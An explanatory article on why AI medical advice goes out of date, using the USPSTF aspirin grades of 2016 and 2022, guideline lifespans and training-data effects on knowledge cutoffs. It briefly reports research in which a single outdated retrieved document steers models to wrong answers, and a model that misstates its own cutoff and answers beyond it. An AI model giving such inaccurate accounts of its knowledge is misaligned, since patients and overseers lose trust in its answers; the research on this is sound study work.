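# Outdated and retracted knowledge in AI medical advice

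## How medical advice loses its support and how AI comes to repeat it

AI systems that answer medical questions sometimes repeat advice that health authorities have since revised. This differs from the better-known fault in which an AI invents a fact or a reference, because the authority did publish the advice and the AI summarises it correctly. A reader who follows the link finds a page that supports the answer and may not show that the advice has changed.

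A claim is grounded if the text of a real source supports it, and current if the relevant authority or evidence still supports it on the day someone asks. Checking an answer against its citation tests only whether the claim is grounded.

### From trials to graded advice

Advice about a drug usually begins with randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to take the drug or not and compare what happens to each group. Single trials disagree, and many are too small to show a modest effect. So other researchers write a systematic review, which gathers and appraises all the research on one question by a stated method and often pools the numbers. A professional society or public body then weighs the benefits in the review against the harms and issues a clinical guideline, a set of recommendations for care. This weighing requires a judgement that no trial contains, such as how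 many bleeds are acceptable to prevent one heart attack.

For preventive care in the United States, that last job falls to the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF). It has 16 members and decides which preventive care patients should get free of charge, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). The Task Force grades its recommendations by letter. A and B mean that it recommends the service, C that the choice should be an individual one, D that it recommends against the service, and I that the evidence is insufficient to judge. Insurers must cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

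Aspirin is a good example to follow through the whole process. It blocks an enzyme that helps blood to clot, which prevents some heart attacks and strokes. The same enzyme helps to protect the stomach lining, so aspirin also causes bleeding. The USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) drew on a review of 13 randomised trials, with 161,680 participants, of aspirin for primary prevention, meaning the prevention of a first heart attack or stroke. Eleven trials of low-dose aspirin gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.88 for a non-fatal heart attack, or about 12% lower odds than without aspirin. Five trials gave the same figure for strokes caused by a clot, the most common kind. Aspirin had no statistically significant effect on deaths. It raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58% and of bleeding inside the skull by 31%.

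The relative size of these effects looked much the same at every age, but older people bleed more often to begin with, so the same relative increase causes more bleeds among them. To weigh the benefits against the harms, the Task Force commissioned a simulation that followed hypothetical patients through life and counted quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life adjusted downward for ill health. People at raised risk who started aspirin in their forties or fifties were modestly better off. Those who started in their sixties ranged from slightly worse off to slightly better off, and they generally lost years of life before that adjustment. People who started in their seventies lost on both measures at essentially every level of risk in the model.

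### The aspirin advice before and after April 2022

Six years earlier, the USPSTF had reached a different conclusion, partly because it counted another benefit. Its *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) found adequate evidence that aspirin lowers the incidence of colorectal cancer after 5 to 10 years of use. By 2022 the USPSTF judged that evidence inadequate. New trials had also appeared by then, and Cleveland Clinic's *Draft USPSTF guidance brings welcome change in advice on aspirin for primary* names three: ASPREE in people aged 70 or older, ARRIVE in people at moderate cardiovascular risk, and ASCEND in people with diabetes.

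Two hypothetical patients, aged 55 and 62, have never had a heart attack or stroke and have no raised risk of bleeding. Each has at least a 10% risk of a first cardiovascular event in the next ten years. Under the 2016 statement, a doctor should have told the 55-year-old to start low-dose aspirin if they could expect to live another ten years and were willing to take it daily for that long. The doctor should have told the 62-year-old that the decision was a personal one. Since 26 April 2022, a doctor should give the 55-year-old roughly the advice the 62-year-old would have received before, that the benefit is small and the choice individual, and should tell the 62-year-old not to start.

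| Age of patient (10-year risk of 10% or more) | 2016 statement | 2022 statement |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Evidence insufficient (I) | Decide individually (C) |
| 55 | Start, under the conditions above (B) | Decide individually (C) |
| 62 | Decide individually (C) | Do not start (D) |
| 72 | Evidence insufficient (I) | Do not start (D) |

The Task Force made no recommendation either way for the 45-year-old patient in 2016 and now makes a mildly permissive one, so the revision did not simply weaken every recommendation.

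All of these grades concern starting aspirin. Someone who was 55 in April 2016 and started aspirin on that year's advice is about 65 in December 2026, and the D grade is not advice for that person to stop. In 2022 the USPSTF treated stopping as a separate decision. Someone who qualified for aspirin at 55 typically has a higher cardiovascular risk in their sixties than someone who first reaches the 10% risk threshold at that age, and so may gain more from continuing than the other would from starting. The Task Force suggested that people might reasonably consider stopping at around 75, and warned patients not to stop without talking to their clinician. An AI answer that "the Task Force advises people over 60 against aspirin" misstates the recommendation by leaving out the word "starting". This is a failure of grounding that someone could catch by comparing the answer with the source.

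The 2022 grades had not changed by late 2026. In July of that year, Avalere Health's *What Does Another USPSTF Meeting Cancellation Mean for Preventive Care Recommendations?* noted that existing recommendations remained in effect and that the Task Force had released no updates since August 2025. AcademyHealth's list of topics from the November 2026 meeting does not include aspirin. MDedge's *These USPSTF recommendations should be your radar* counts 19 recommendations that the Task Force revisited in 2022, and only the one on aspirin underwent a major revision, so aspirin is not typical of how often such advice changes.

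### How old advice gets into an AI's answer

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns from a vast body of text. Training stores what the model learns, about aspirin for example, in a very large collection of numbers called weights, without attaching dates or page references. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which little or none of the training text was written.

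A model with a training cutoff before April 2022 could have learned only the old grades, and a later cutoff does not guarantee that it learned the new ones. Llama 3.1, an open Meta model tested in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026), has a reported cutoff of December 2023. Writers had about twenty months before that cutoff to discuss the new aspirin statement, while doctors, newspapers and health websites had six years to repeat the old one. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues asked 14 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, about changed guidelines. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer and did not drop sharply at the cutoff. One plausible reason, they suggest, is that newer guidance appears less often in training text.

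The usual remedy is retrieval. The system looks up documents when a question comes in and gives them to the model along with the question, so the answer no longer depends on the weights alone. This works if the search finds the 2022 statement, but it may instead find the 2016 statement, which is official and carefully argued but obsolete. Ahmed and colleagues found, on models up to GPT-5.5, that one such document can make a model answer incorrectly when it would have been right without the document.

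### Four ways a grounded claim stops being safe to repeat

The 62-year-old patient is the clearest example of superseded, or outdated, advice. "Decide for yourself" was valid when the Task Force issued it, but the Task Force has since replaced it with "do not start". An AI that repeats the old recommendation should give the new one instead.

For the patient of 55 the matter is subtler. Aspirin remains an option, and the Task Force still sees a net benefit, only a small one. What has gone is the force of the advice, from "start" to "consider". A downgraded recommendation is one that still stands but with weaker force, or for fewer patients. This kind of change is easy to miss because the old and the new answer share most of their words, and a checker looking for a contradiction may find none. Yet a patient who hears "the Task Force recommends aspirin at your age" has received advice that the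 Task Force withdrew. (The document is superseded in both cases. It is the advice inside it that went two different ways.)

A retracted study is a published paper that its journal has formally withdrawn, for error, misconduct or another reason. Suppose a journal withdrew one of the five trials behind the stroke figure. The pooled result was only just statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.00, so removing one trial might make it non-significant or might change nothing. Someone would have to recalculate the result to find out. The C grade for the 55-year-old patient would stay in force until the Task Force reviewed the subject again, and the panel works from an annual list of priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*. A recommendation can therefore remain in force after some of its supporting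 evidence has been retracted. In that case, an AI could still correctly say that the Task Force grades this C, but it would be wrong to cite the withdrawn trial as proof that aspirin prevents strokes.

Other recommendations are disputed, with recognised authorities giving conflicting advice at the same time. In March 2019 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) issued a guideline on low-dose aspirin. I.M. Matters' *New guideline recommends low-dose aspirin for many fewer patients* (2019) reports that the drug "might be considered" for select adults aged 40 to 70 who are at higher cardiovascular risk but not at increased risk of bleeding. The Task Force quoted that advice in its 2022 statement but recommended against aspirin for everyone aged 60 and over. The two bodies roughly agreed about patients of 55 and those over 70, but conflicted on patients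 in their sixties. Neither position was outdated, so an honest reply to a patient of 62 would have had to mention both.

The two bodies also grade on different scales. PcMED Project's *ACC / AHA Guideline Recommendations* lists the cardiologists' advice as class IIb, a weak recommendation, based on level A evidence. The A there describes the quality of the trials, whereas on the Task Force's scale it is the strongest grade a recommendation can get, and aspirin did not receive it in either statement. Someone who confused the two scales could mistake the cardiologists' "might be considered" for a strong recommendation.

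### The validity period

What separates grounded from current is time, and a little notation makes that exact. Ahmed and colleagues assign each piece of old evidence a validity period, the span of dates during which what it recommends applies. Call the period I and let t be a date. Then

g(t) = 1 if t lies inside I, and g(t) = 0 otherwise.

Now take the sentence "The Task Force leaves it to people in their sixties at raised cardiovascular risk to decide whether to start aspirin", with a link to the 2016 statement. Its period runs from 12 April 2016 up to, but not including, 26 April 2022. On 1 June 2018, g(t) = 1 and the sentence is right. On 1 June 2023, g(t) = 0 and the sentence is wrong. The wording and the link are the same on both days, and so is the recommendation at the other end of the link. (Even the opening date is a little soft. The statement's own page bears the date 11 April,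 while the press bulletin, the USPSTF's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Publishes Final Recommendation Statement on Aspirin Use* (2016), bears 12 April.)

Whether a sentence is grounded in a document depends only on the sentence and the document, so a check that compares the two must return the same verdict in 2018 and in 2023. Comparing them more carefully will not show whether the advice is still current. Advice can also be current without being grounded, as it would be if an AI told the 62-year-old patient not to start aspirin and cited the 2016 statement, which does not support that advice.

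Most of the practical trouble comes from the end of the period in which a recommendation is current. The members who signed the 2016 statement could not have included that date, because they did not know when the statement would be replaced. Someone has to add it afterwards, and the USPSTF has done so on the page of the full statement, where a banner reads "This Recommendation is out of date" and points to the 2022 version. But the same advice is still online in the short announcement that accompanied the statement, the USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement*. It begins with the news that the Task Force "released today" a statement on aspirin, followed directly by the advice for people in their fifties and sixties. A search tool that retrieved this announcement instead of the page with the banner would give the model an outdated recommendation that appears new.

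Each recommendation in a document has its own validity period. The 2016 and 2022 aspirin statements both suggest 81 mg a day as a pragmatic dose. An AI that cited the 2016 page for the dose would be citing an obsolete document for a claim that is still current, and a filter that removed everything under the banner would remove the dose too. That would do little harm here because the newer page repeats it, but more could be lost when an update is narrower than the document it replaces. The 2022 statement, for example, no longer makes any recommendation about preventing colorectal cancer, which the 2016 version also covered.

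### Was it ever correct?

The aspirin grades fit the description of an AI repeating a claim that was "once correctly grounded". In other cases, that description obscures some problems, mostly about whether the grounding was ever correct.

Suppose a large fourteenth aspirin trial reported a sharp fall in deaths. Reviewers pooled it with the rest, a panel recommended aspirin because of it, and doctors reasonably believed the result. Years later, it emerged that the investigators had made the patients up. The claim "the panel recommends aspirin" was true for as long as the recommendation stood, so it has an ordinary validity period. The claim "aspirin sharply reduces deaths, as this trial shows" never had any support, although nobody outside the research team could have known, and a retraction would only show when the fraud was discovered. Doctors were justified in believing this claim, but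 it was false from the start, so it was not knowledge that went out of date. The date of discovery still matters for judging an AI, since no system can fairly be blamed for missing a fraud that had fooled the whole profession.

A medical claim can remain well supported after a paper behind it is retracted for plagiarism. Suppose a journal retracts a paper because it contained passages copied from another, but ten independent trials support its finding that aspirin increases bleeding. The fix is to keep the claim and replace the citation. A rule that deleted every claim with a retracted paper behind it would remove a true warning about aspirin's main harm. If data had been copied too, however, a reviewer who pooled both papers would have counted the same patients twice, and the size of the effect would need to be rechecked even if its direction held.

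A check against a list of retractions would miss a study that specialists have stopped believing but no journal has withdrawn. Something milder happened in the aspirin evidence, without any misconduct. The Women's Health Study, a large American trial, reported fewer colorectal cancers among aspirin users after 17.5 years of follow-up, with an odds ratio of 0.82. That result helped to sustain the argument that aspirin protects against cancer, but longer follow-up showed that the effect did not persist between 17.5 and 26 years. The original paper is honest and there is no reason to retract it, though it now carries less weight. The later result would have been especially hard for an automatic system to find, because the USPSTF's 2022 statement cites it as a written communication from a Harvard researcher, dated 23 November 2020. Anyone working from the open literature may have had no sign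 that the published finding had weakened until the USPSTF wrote about that communication.

Finally, a reader may want the old advice. A patient may wonder why a doctor put her on aspirin in 2015, or a lawyer or historian may need to know what the standard was. The right value of t is then 2015, when neither the 2016 nor the 2022 statement was in force. The journal version of the 2016 statement, *Aspirin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016), has the description "Update of the 2009 USPSTF recommendation", so the 2009 text is the one to consult. An AI that answered with the 2016 or 2022 grades would be wrong. Language models do badly at such questions. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in their questions so that an older guideline became the right one to follow, the models' accuracy fell to between a quarter and a little over half of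 their accuracy on up-to-date advice.

Every medical question has two dates, the day someone asks it and the day it is about. These are usually the same, so people leave the second one out. A claim is safe to repeat when the record, as it stands on the day of asking, supports it for the day the question is about. This rule covers the fraud, the plagiarism and the patient from 2015.

### Where "the newest source wins" breaks down

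Telling the system to prefer the most recent document is a sensible first attempt at fixing these problems, but it isn't always reliable. The rule is easy to apply because documents usually have dates that a computer can sort by, and it correctly selects the 2022 aspirin statement over the 2016 one. It can fail when the system also has to consider other documents.

A newer article was published on 2 December 2026. *CV Risk From Poor Aspirin Adherence Shrinks With Age, Treatment Time* (Steinzor, 2026) described a study of people already taking low-dose aspirin. Those who stopped had a 46% higher risk of major cardiovascular events than those who took it faithfully, a difference of 11.7 percentage points over eight years. An AI system that always favored the newest source might well tell the 62-year-old patient that aspirin is important. But the study has no bearing on whether this patient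 should start aspirin, because it compared stopping with continuing. The people in the study also seem to have been far sicker. Of them, 28% had a major event within a median of 4.7 years, while the Task Force's threshold is a 10% risk over ten years. The two figures may not cover the same events, but the gap is wide.

New evidence on the right question can mislead too, if it comes from one trial. In ASPREE, published in 2018, people taking aspirin died of colorectal cancer more often than people who were not, with an odds ratio of 1.74. A rule that favors the newest evidence would replace the older studies that pointed the other way with this result. The USPSTF wrote that the result was not firm evidence of harm, but counted it among several reasons to doubt the supposed benefit. Pooling old and new trials limits the influence of any single result, and discarding the old ones would exclude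 most of the 161,680 participants.

ASPREE and its companion trials gave evidence against routine aspirin years before the Task Force changed its advice in 2022. Cardiologists had changed theirs in 2019. A system that followed the trials closely would have advised caution about aspirin sooner than one that waited for the Task Force's official grade. The rule still has that advantage here, but relying on it is risky because early trials can turn out to be wrong.

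Drafts cause similar confusion. The Task Force had its draft aspirin advice open for public comment from 12 October to 8 November 2021. During those weeks, the draft was the newest text from the most relevant authority, but it was not yet in effect, and the 2016 grades remained official for another five months. A careful answer in November 2021 would have given the 2016 grade and mentioned the draft.

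A document's date can be wrong, or it can be accurate without showing when the advice was current. The EE+ POEM Archive's *USPSTF* (2026), a subscription summary for clinicians, lists the 2016 advice under the heading "Some adults should take aspirin to prevent CVD, colorectal cancer". The archive's suggested citation gives the year as 2026, presumably because the publisher dates the archive as a whole, so sorting by year puts the entry above the 2022 statement. In experiments, Ahmed and colleagues found that favouring recent documents helped when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. They conclude that publication date and period of validity are different kinds of information, and that systems should record the period of validity explicitly where they can.

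A later document from one authority also does not repeal an earlier one from another. The Task Force's 2022 D grade replaced its own 2016 C grade, but not the 2019 ACC/AHA guideline, which cardiologists could still follow in good conscience. Always preferring the newest document would have decided that disagreement by publication date, and would have favored the ACC/AHA guideline if it had been published after the D grade.

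The rule holds only among successive final statements by the same body on the same question for the same patients. Even then, following it gives only the latest advice, which may be far behind the evidence. AcademyHealth reports that the Task Force had not met to take up recommendations between March 2025 and its November 2026 meeting, and that a draft on vitamin D and calcium, pending since 2024, was still not on the agenda. When a search finds no newer statement, the evidence may still support the existing advice, or the panel may just not have met.

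## How quickly medical recommendations go out of date

The longer medical advice usually lasts, the more of what a model learned two years ago it can still safely repeat. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) aims to update its topics every five years, according to its *Procedure Manual Section 2. Topic Selection, Prioritization, and Updating*. Its 2016 aspirin grades lasted six years.

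### How guideline bodies decide when to update

Many guideline bodies revise their recommendations on a fixed timetable. The American cardiology societies generally publish full revisions every five years, according to their *Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (2016), and they regard each guideline as current until they update or replace it. The European and North American *guidelines for treatment of functional constipation* in children suggest commissioning an update within three years to publish it within five.

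Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that scheduled reviews can waste effort where research moves slowly and come too late where it moves fast. Many bodies therefore also start reviews in response to events such as a major new study. Under an earlier rule, the USPSTF began an update about three and a half years after releasing a recommendation, or sooner if a landmark study appeared. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, has more than 350 to keep current. It once planned to check each one every two years, with a more thorough check at four and eight years. NICE (2025) now decides how closely to monitor each piece of guidance at publication, and can change that decision when new information arrives.

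The developers of a "living" guideline look for new evidence continuously and can revise one recommendation without reopening the rest. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) describes how NICE did this during the pandemic. Staff searched for new studies every week and checked on unfinished trials every month. NICE could update its recommendations in response to a relevant study, a drug's withdrawal from the market, a change in policy, or data showing that the disease had changed. It published updates an average of 29 days after deciding to make them.

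Updating at that pace takes a lot of resources. *Prioritising Recommendations for Conversion to Living Mode in the Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* reserves it for important questions on which the evidence is uncertain and new studies could change the answer. Even reviews labelled "living" can be out of date. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined 25 living reviews from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. By June 2023, review authors had never updated 13 of them, yet 20 of the 25 were still officially living. The 16 treatment and prevention reviews that the researchers could check included 118 trials but were missing another 119 that seemed eligible. One review author told the researchers that her team saw no need for further updates but had no way to show readers this. An AI system that assumed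 every "living" review was up to date would often have been wrong.

### What happens to the old version

When a society publishes a new guideline in a journal, the old one usually stays in the archive. Guan and colleagues built their test from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and assembled 3,411 guideline histories, each linking a guideline to at least one earlier version from the same organisation. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, had GPT-5 judge which document had directly replaced which from titles, dates, issuing organisations and other clues, which gave 1,266 replacements. For 379 of these, they obtained usable full text of both the old and the new version. A search tool with access to the same papers could retrieve either version.

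Some bodies label old advice. The USPSTF's *Topic Selection and Overview of Updating Process* describes a website that identifies recommendations as active or inactive. But much old advice remains in circulation. *Developing a strategy for identifying recommendations prioritized for implementation* classified 958 recommendations from Colombia's health ministry and the World Health Organization, and found 44% outdated (54% of the ministry's and 29% of the WHO's).

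### How long guidelines and reviews stay valid

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), the best-known measurement, assessed 17 guidelines from this US government agency (AHRQ). Researchers surveyed the experts who had written the guidelines and searched for new evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not reach a verdict on the last. Using survival analysis, a method for estimating how long patients live after a diagnosis, they estimated that 90% of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years but only about half after 5.8 years. All 17 were still in circulation at the time, and AHRQ (2002) published a recommendation to withdraw almost half of them.

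Seventeen guidelines from one agency are a small sample, but NICE reports a similar pattern. An analysis of its guidelines found that 14% needed a substantial update three years after publication, and about 50% after five.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005. The researchers looked for signals that a review needed updating, such as a main result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that changed in size by at least half, or new information about harm. Half the reviews had such a signal within 5.5 years, and 23% had one within two years. In 7%, the signal had appeared before the review was published, since reviewers stop searching for trials some time before their work comes out. Reviews on cardiovascular topics reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of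 the others.

A patient usually asks about one recommendation, which can still be valid when other parts of its guideline are out of date. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* (Hellbrecht, Könsgen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which 20% of recommendations became outdated within three years. That research followed 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines and found that 92% were still valid after one year, 86% after two, 81% after three and 78% after four. These percentages are rough because the assessors agreed poorly about which new studies were important enough to justify an update.

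### What panels did with their strongest advice

The studies above mostly count evidence that should prompt an update, whereas Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) examined what panels did when they revised their guidelines. They tracked 619 class I recommendations, the strongest kind, from 11 American cardiology guidelines into the next version of each. The panels kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9%, and omitted 11%. Omissions are difficult for an AI system to handle because no sentence in the new guideline contradicts the old advice.

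Guidelines varied widely around this average, with one keeping only 15% of its class I recommendations and another keeping 94%. Panels also kept more of the recommendations that had stronger evidence: 90.5% of those supported by several randomised studies, 81% of those based on a single trial or observational data, and 74% of those based on opinion. A "strong" recommendation may therefore not last long if little evidence supports it. Such recommendations are still common in cardiology. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* found that only 3–9% of recommendations in guidelines from 2013 to 2024 on heart rhythm, congenital and valve disease, and general cardiology had the highest level of evidence.

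The sharpest kind of change is a medical reversal, in which a randomised trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than an older or lesser standard of care. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* identified 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. The share was 24% among the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. The other 1,373 tested new treatments, so they could not produce a reversal by this definition.

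Neither percentage measures how much of medicine is wrong or how fast it changes. Researchers may be more likely to test practices they already doubt, and the study counted reversals without measuring how long each practice had lasted. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive on 28%. The researchers found no review for the rest. The paper does give dates for one example, bevacizumab. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew that approval in November 2011, after research had shown that the drug did not improve overall survival.

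### How much a two-year-old model has missed

These measurements allow a rough estimate of how much of a model's knowledge has gone out of date. Suppose that half of a set of recommendations is outdated after h years, and that the rate is constant. A constant rate means that any advice still valid today has the same chance of lapsing over the next year, however old it is. The share outdated after t years is then

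1 − 2^(−t/h).

For a model whose knowledge is two years old, t = 2. With the AHRQ figure of h = 5.8, the exponent is −2/5.8, or about −0.345. Two to that power is about 0.79, so by this formula, about 21% of the guidelines would be out of date.

| What researchers followed | Half outdated after | Formula, at two years | Measured, at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHRQ guidelines | 5.8 years | 21% | At most 10% |
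| NICE guidelines | About 5 years | 24% | At most 14% |
| Systematic reviews | 5.5 years | 22% | 23% |
| Single Spanish recommendations | About 11 years (projected from year four) | 12% | 14% |

The formula fits reviews and single recommendations well, but it overstates how many whole guidelines go out of date early by a factor of about two. Guidelines seem to stay current for a few years and then go out of date quickly, perhaps because assessors call a guideline outdated only after several changes accumulate.

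The formula assumes that guidelines go out of date at a constant rate, so it overestimates how many new guidelines lapse and underestimates how many older ones do. By the NICE figures, 86 of every 100 guidelines are still sound at three years and about 50 at five. Among guidelines that were three years old and still sound at a model's knowledge cutoff, about 42% (36 of 86) therefore lapse in the next two years, while the formula predicts 24%. A model learns from both new and older guidelines, so these errors partly cancel. Two years after the cutoff, a reasonable first guess is that a fifth to a quarter of whole guidelines have lapsed, and about one in seven single recommendations.

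Those guesses can be far off in a particular field. McFarlane and colleagues followed 1,182 of NICE's COVID-19 recommendations and found that half had been updated or withdrawn within 739 days. For advice on drugs, it took only 335 days. The changes also came in bunches. Three quarters of the recommendations had changed by day 781, which would have taken 1,478 days at a constant rate. About a quarter therefore changed within six weeks, probably because the study counted every recommendation in a withdrawn or merged guideline as changed. A model that is nearly up to date on a subject can be badly out of date a month later.

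The estimate also assumes that everything in the model is as current as its knowledge cutoff. Training text seems to contain relatively little of the newer guidance, so the knowledge in a model with a two-year-old cutoff may in effect be more than two years old.

### Changes that matter to a patient

Many updates don't change the advice. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* tracked 682 Cochrane reviews published in 2010, 293 of which had an update by June 2017. Of those updates, 204 pooled trials on the review's main outcome, and only eight of those changed their conclusion. More than half of the 204 had added no new trials to that analysis.

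Guideline bodies also edit pages for reasons unrelated to evidence. NICE routinely repairs broken links and changes standard wording without altering what a recommendation means. In its COVID-19 guidelines, recommendations that received minor updates had lasted a median of 100 days before the update, compared with 739 days for those that received major updates. Even a "major" update might be a new evidence review that confirmed the existing advice. A developer who treated every edited page as a change in medical advice would flag many changes that weren't.

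Zeng and colleagues tried to separate clinical changes from changes in wording and background. They had GPT-5 compare 379 pairs of old and new guidelines, then check each supposed clinical change again in a separate pass. After this check, 308 pairs (81%) still had at least one clinical change. The true share may be higher, because the instructions told the model to leave out doubtful cases.

The 308 pairs contained 1,709 changes. Almost a third, 541, were additions, while only 148 removed or replaced a recommendation. Most of the others adjusted existing advice, including 152 that changed a dose or schedule, 149 that changed how strong or certain a recommendation was, and 169 that widened or narrowed the group of patients it covered. An outdated answer will therefore more often be incomplete or wrong in one detail than the opposite of current advice, though one wrong detail, such as a dose,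 can still injure someone.

### Slow guideline bodies and slow AI systems

AI medical advice can be out of date because the AI doesn't use the latest guideline, or because that guideline doesn't reflect the latest trials. Hellbrecht and colleagues measured the second kind of delay in Germany, using 49 plain-language patient guides and the professional guidelines behind them. The median time from the literature search to publication was 25 months for the professional guidelines and 36 months for the patient versions.

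A model whose knowledge ends in December 2024 is two years behind on guidelines if, in December 2026, it repeats one published just before that cutoff. With the typical delay of German guideline panels, it is about four years behind on trials, or five if it learned the advice from a patient version published at the same time. Retrieving the current guideline would remove the model's two-year delay but not the panel's.

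That delay varies widely in cancer guidelines. Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025), in *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, traced 22 treatments newly recommended in German guidelines between 2022 and 2024. On average, the recommendation came 1.7 years after publication of a phase III trial, the large kind that usually precedes approval. For recommendations based on smaller, earlier-phase trials, the average was three years. One recommendation took almost 12 years, while a few came before the trial results were published. Delays occur even when guidelines are revised often. *The lifecycle and evolution of new regimens* counted 50 versions of one American guideline on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, between 2000 and 2021, yet new drug combinations took a median of 15 months to get from first data to the guideline.

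People often quote a much longer delay of 17 years from research to practice. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* re-examined the usual source for that number, whose own analysis gave an average of 15.6 years from a landmark study until half of eligible care followed its findings. The evidence took 6.3 years to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, and clinicians took another 9.3 years to adopt it. The figure reflects clinicians' habits more than the age of guidelines, but a model trained on textbooks and reviews can inherit the first part of the delay.

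An examiner who marks answers against the latest guideline will give full marks to a model that repeats advice a later trial has undermined, and will mark a model wrong for departing from the guideline because of that trial, whether or not the trial holds up. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points to references such as BMJ Best Practice and UpToDate, whose editors add new evidence continuously between guideline revisions. Marking against those would shorten the delay, but their editors, instead of the guideline panel, would then decide when a new trial should change the advice.

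## Old recommendations in what a model learned in training

A chatbot that answers without looking anything up relies on its weights, the numbers set during training. Training goes through text a word or part of a word at a time, adjusting the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. This process doesn't check whether a sentence is still true, so a 2018 page telling people of 55 to start aspirin affects the weights in the same way as a 2023 page telling them to decide for themselves.

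### Why training favours older advice

Old advice has usually had more time to spread, and the 2016 aspirin grades had 72 months. Suppose that articles about aspirin appeared at a steady rate, that every writer switched to the new advice on the day it came out, and that nobody took an old page down. Text gathered up to December 2023 would then contain 72 months of old articles and 20 months of new ones, so 78% of the articles would give outdated advice. In text gathered up to December 2025, the share would still be 62%. The new advice would draw level only in April 2028, six years after the change. (In practice a revision gets a burst of news coverage, which shortens the wait, and some writers go on copying the old advice, which lengthens it.)

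Training pushes a model towards the proportions in its text. Take all the sentences that begin "People of 55 at raised risk should", and suppose that a share f of them continue with "start" and the rest with "consider", with nothing else to tell the two groups apart. If the model gives "start" a probability of p, the average penalty that training reduces is

−f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = f. With f at 0.78, the model ends up giving "start" a probability of 78%. Researchers often test models at a setting that always picks the most probable word. At that setting the model would answer "start" every time, although more than a fifth of the text disagreed.

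If every old sentence mentioned 2016 and every new one 2022, the model could learn both versions and give the right one for the year in the question. But many web pages have no date, or put it far from the advice. Developers also mix text from many years together, so the order of training doesn't show which advice came later. They then train the model further on examples of good answers, which can shift the balance between old and new advice. The calculation above therefore describes a tendency and can't be used to predict what a particular model will answer.

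Few developers publish their training text, but those of the OLMo models do. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched OLMo's text, which contains about three trillion words and word-parts, for mentions of Cochrane's systematic reviews. The name of the journal that publishes the reviews appeared 144,493 times. They also searched for the title of every review in a collection of 16,501, and the average count per title fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Cochrane often keeps a title when it updates a review, so a title count cannot always show which version a writer meant. A mention of a review also doesn't prove that the model learned its conclusion. Still, the pattern is consistent with older findings having had longer to be copied.

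### The stated cutoff and the effective one

A stated knowledge cutoff gives the date of the newest text in the training data, but not the age of the rest. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) proposed also measuring a model's effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model matches most closely. For about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, they collected a version from each month between April 2016 and April 2023. They then computed the model's perplexity on each version, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

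Pythia, an open research model, best matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that its developers had included three times in its training text. RedPajama best matched versions from mid-2019, even though its developers had included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training text were versions from before 2023.

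Most of those old Wikipedia versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawl made in 2023 picks up whatever is online that year, including copies of Wikipedia pages that date back to 2016. The software developers use to remove duplicates often missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbering. The developers of one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still best matched versions from around January 2020 because other sites had copied the pages.

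Cheng and colleagues also tested a version of Pythia whose developers had removed duplicates, including the deliberate extra copies of Wikipedia, and found that its effective cutoff was earlier. This suggests that developers can influence which version of a text a model learns by repeating that version, so the makers of a medical model could repeat current guidelines. Removing duplicates more aggressively could backfire, because a new guideline often repeats most of the old one and a filter might discard the new one. The size of the gap may not carry over to medical advice in newer models, since all of these models date from 2024 or earlier and Wikipedia articles differ from medical guidelines.

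At least one newer model does show a gap between its declared cutoff and its reliable knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used questions about dated events to estimate that the reliable knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, ends in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024. When asked, the model gave September 2021, so a chatbot's answer about how current it is can be wrong by years. The model also answered questions about later events when it should have declined.

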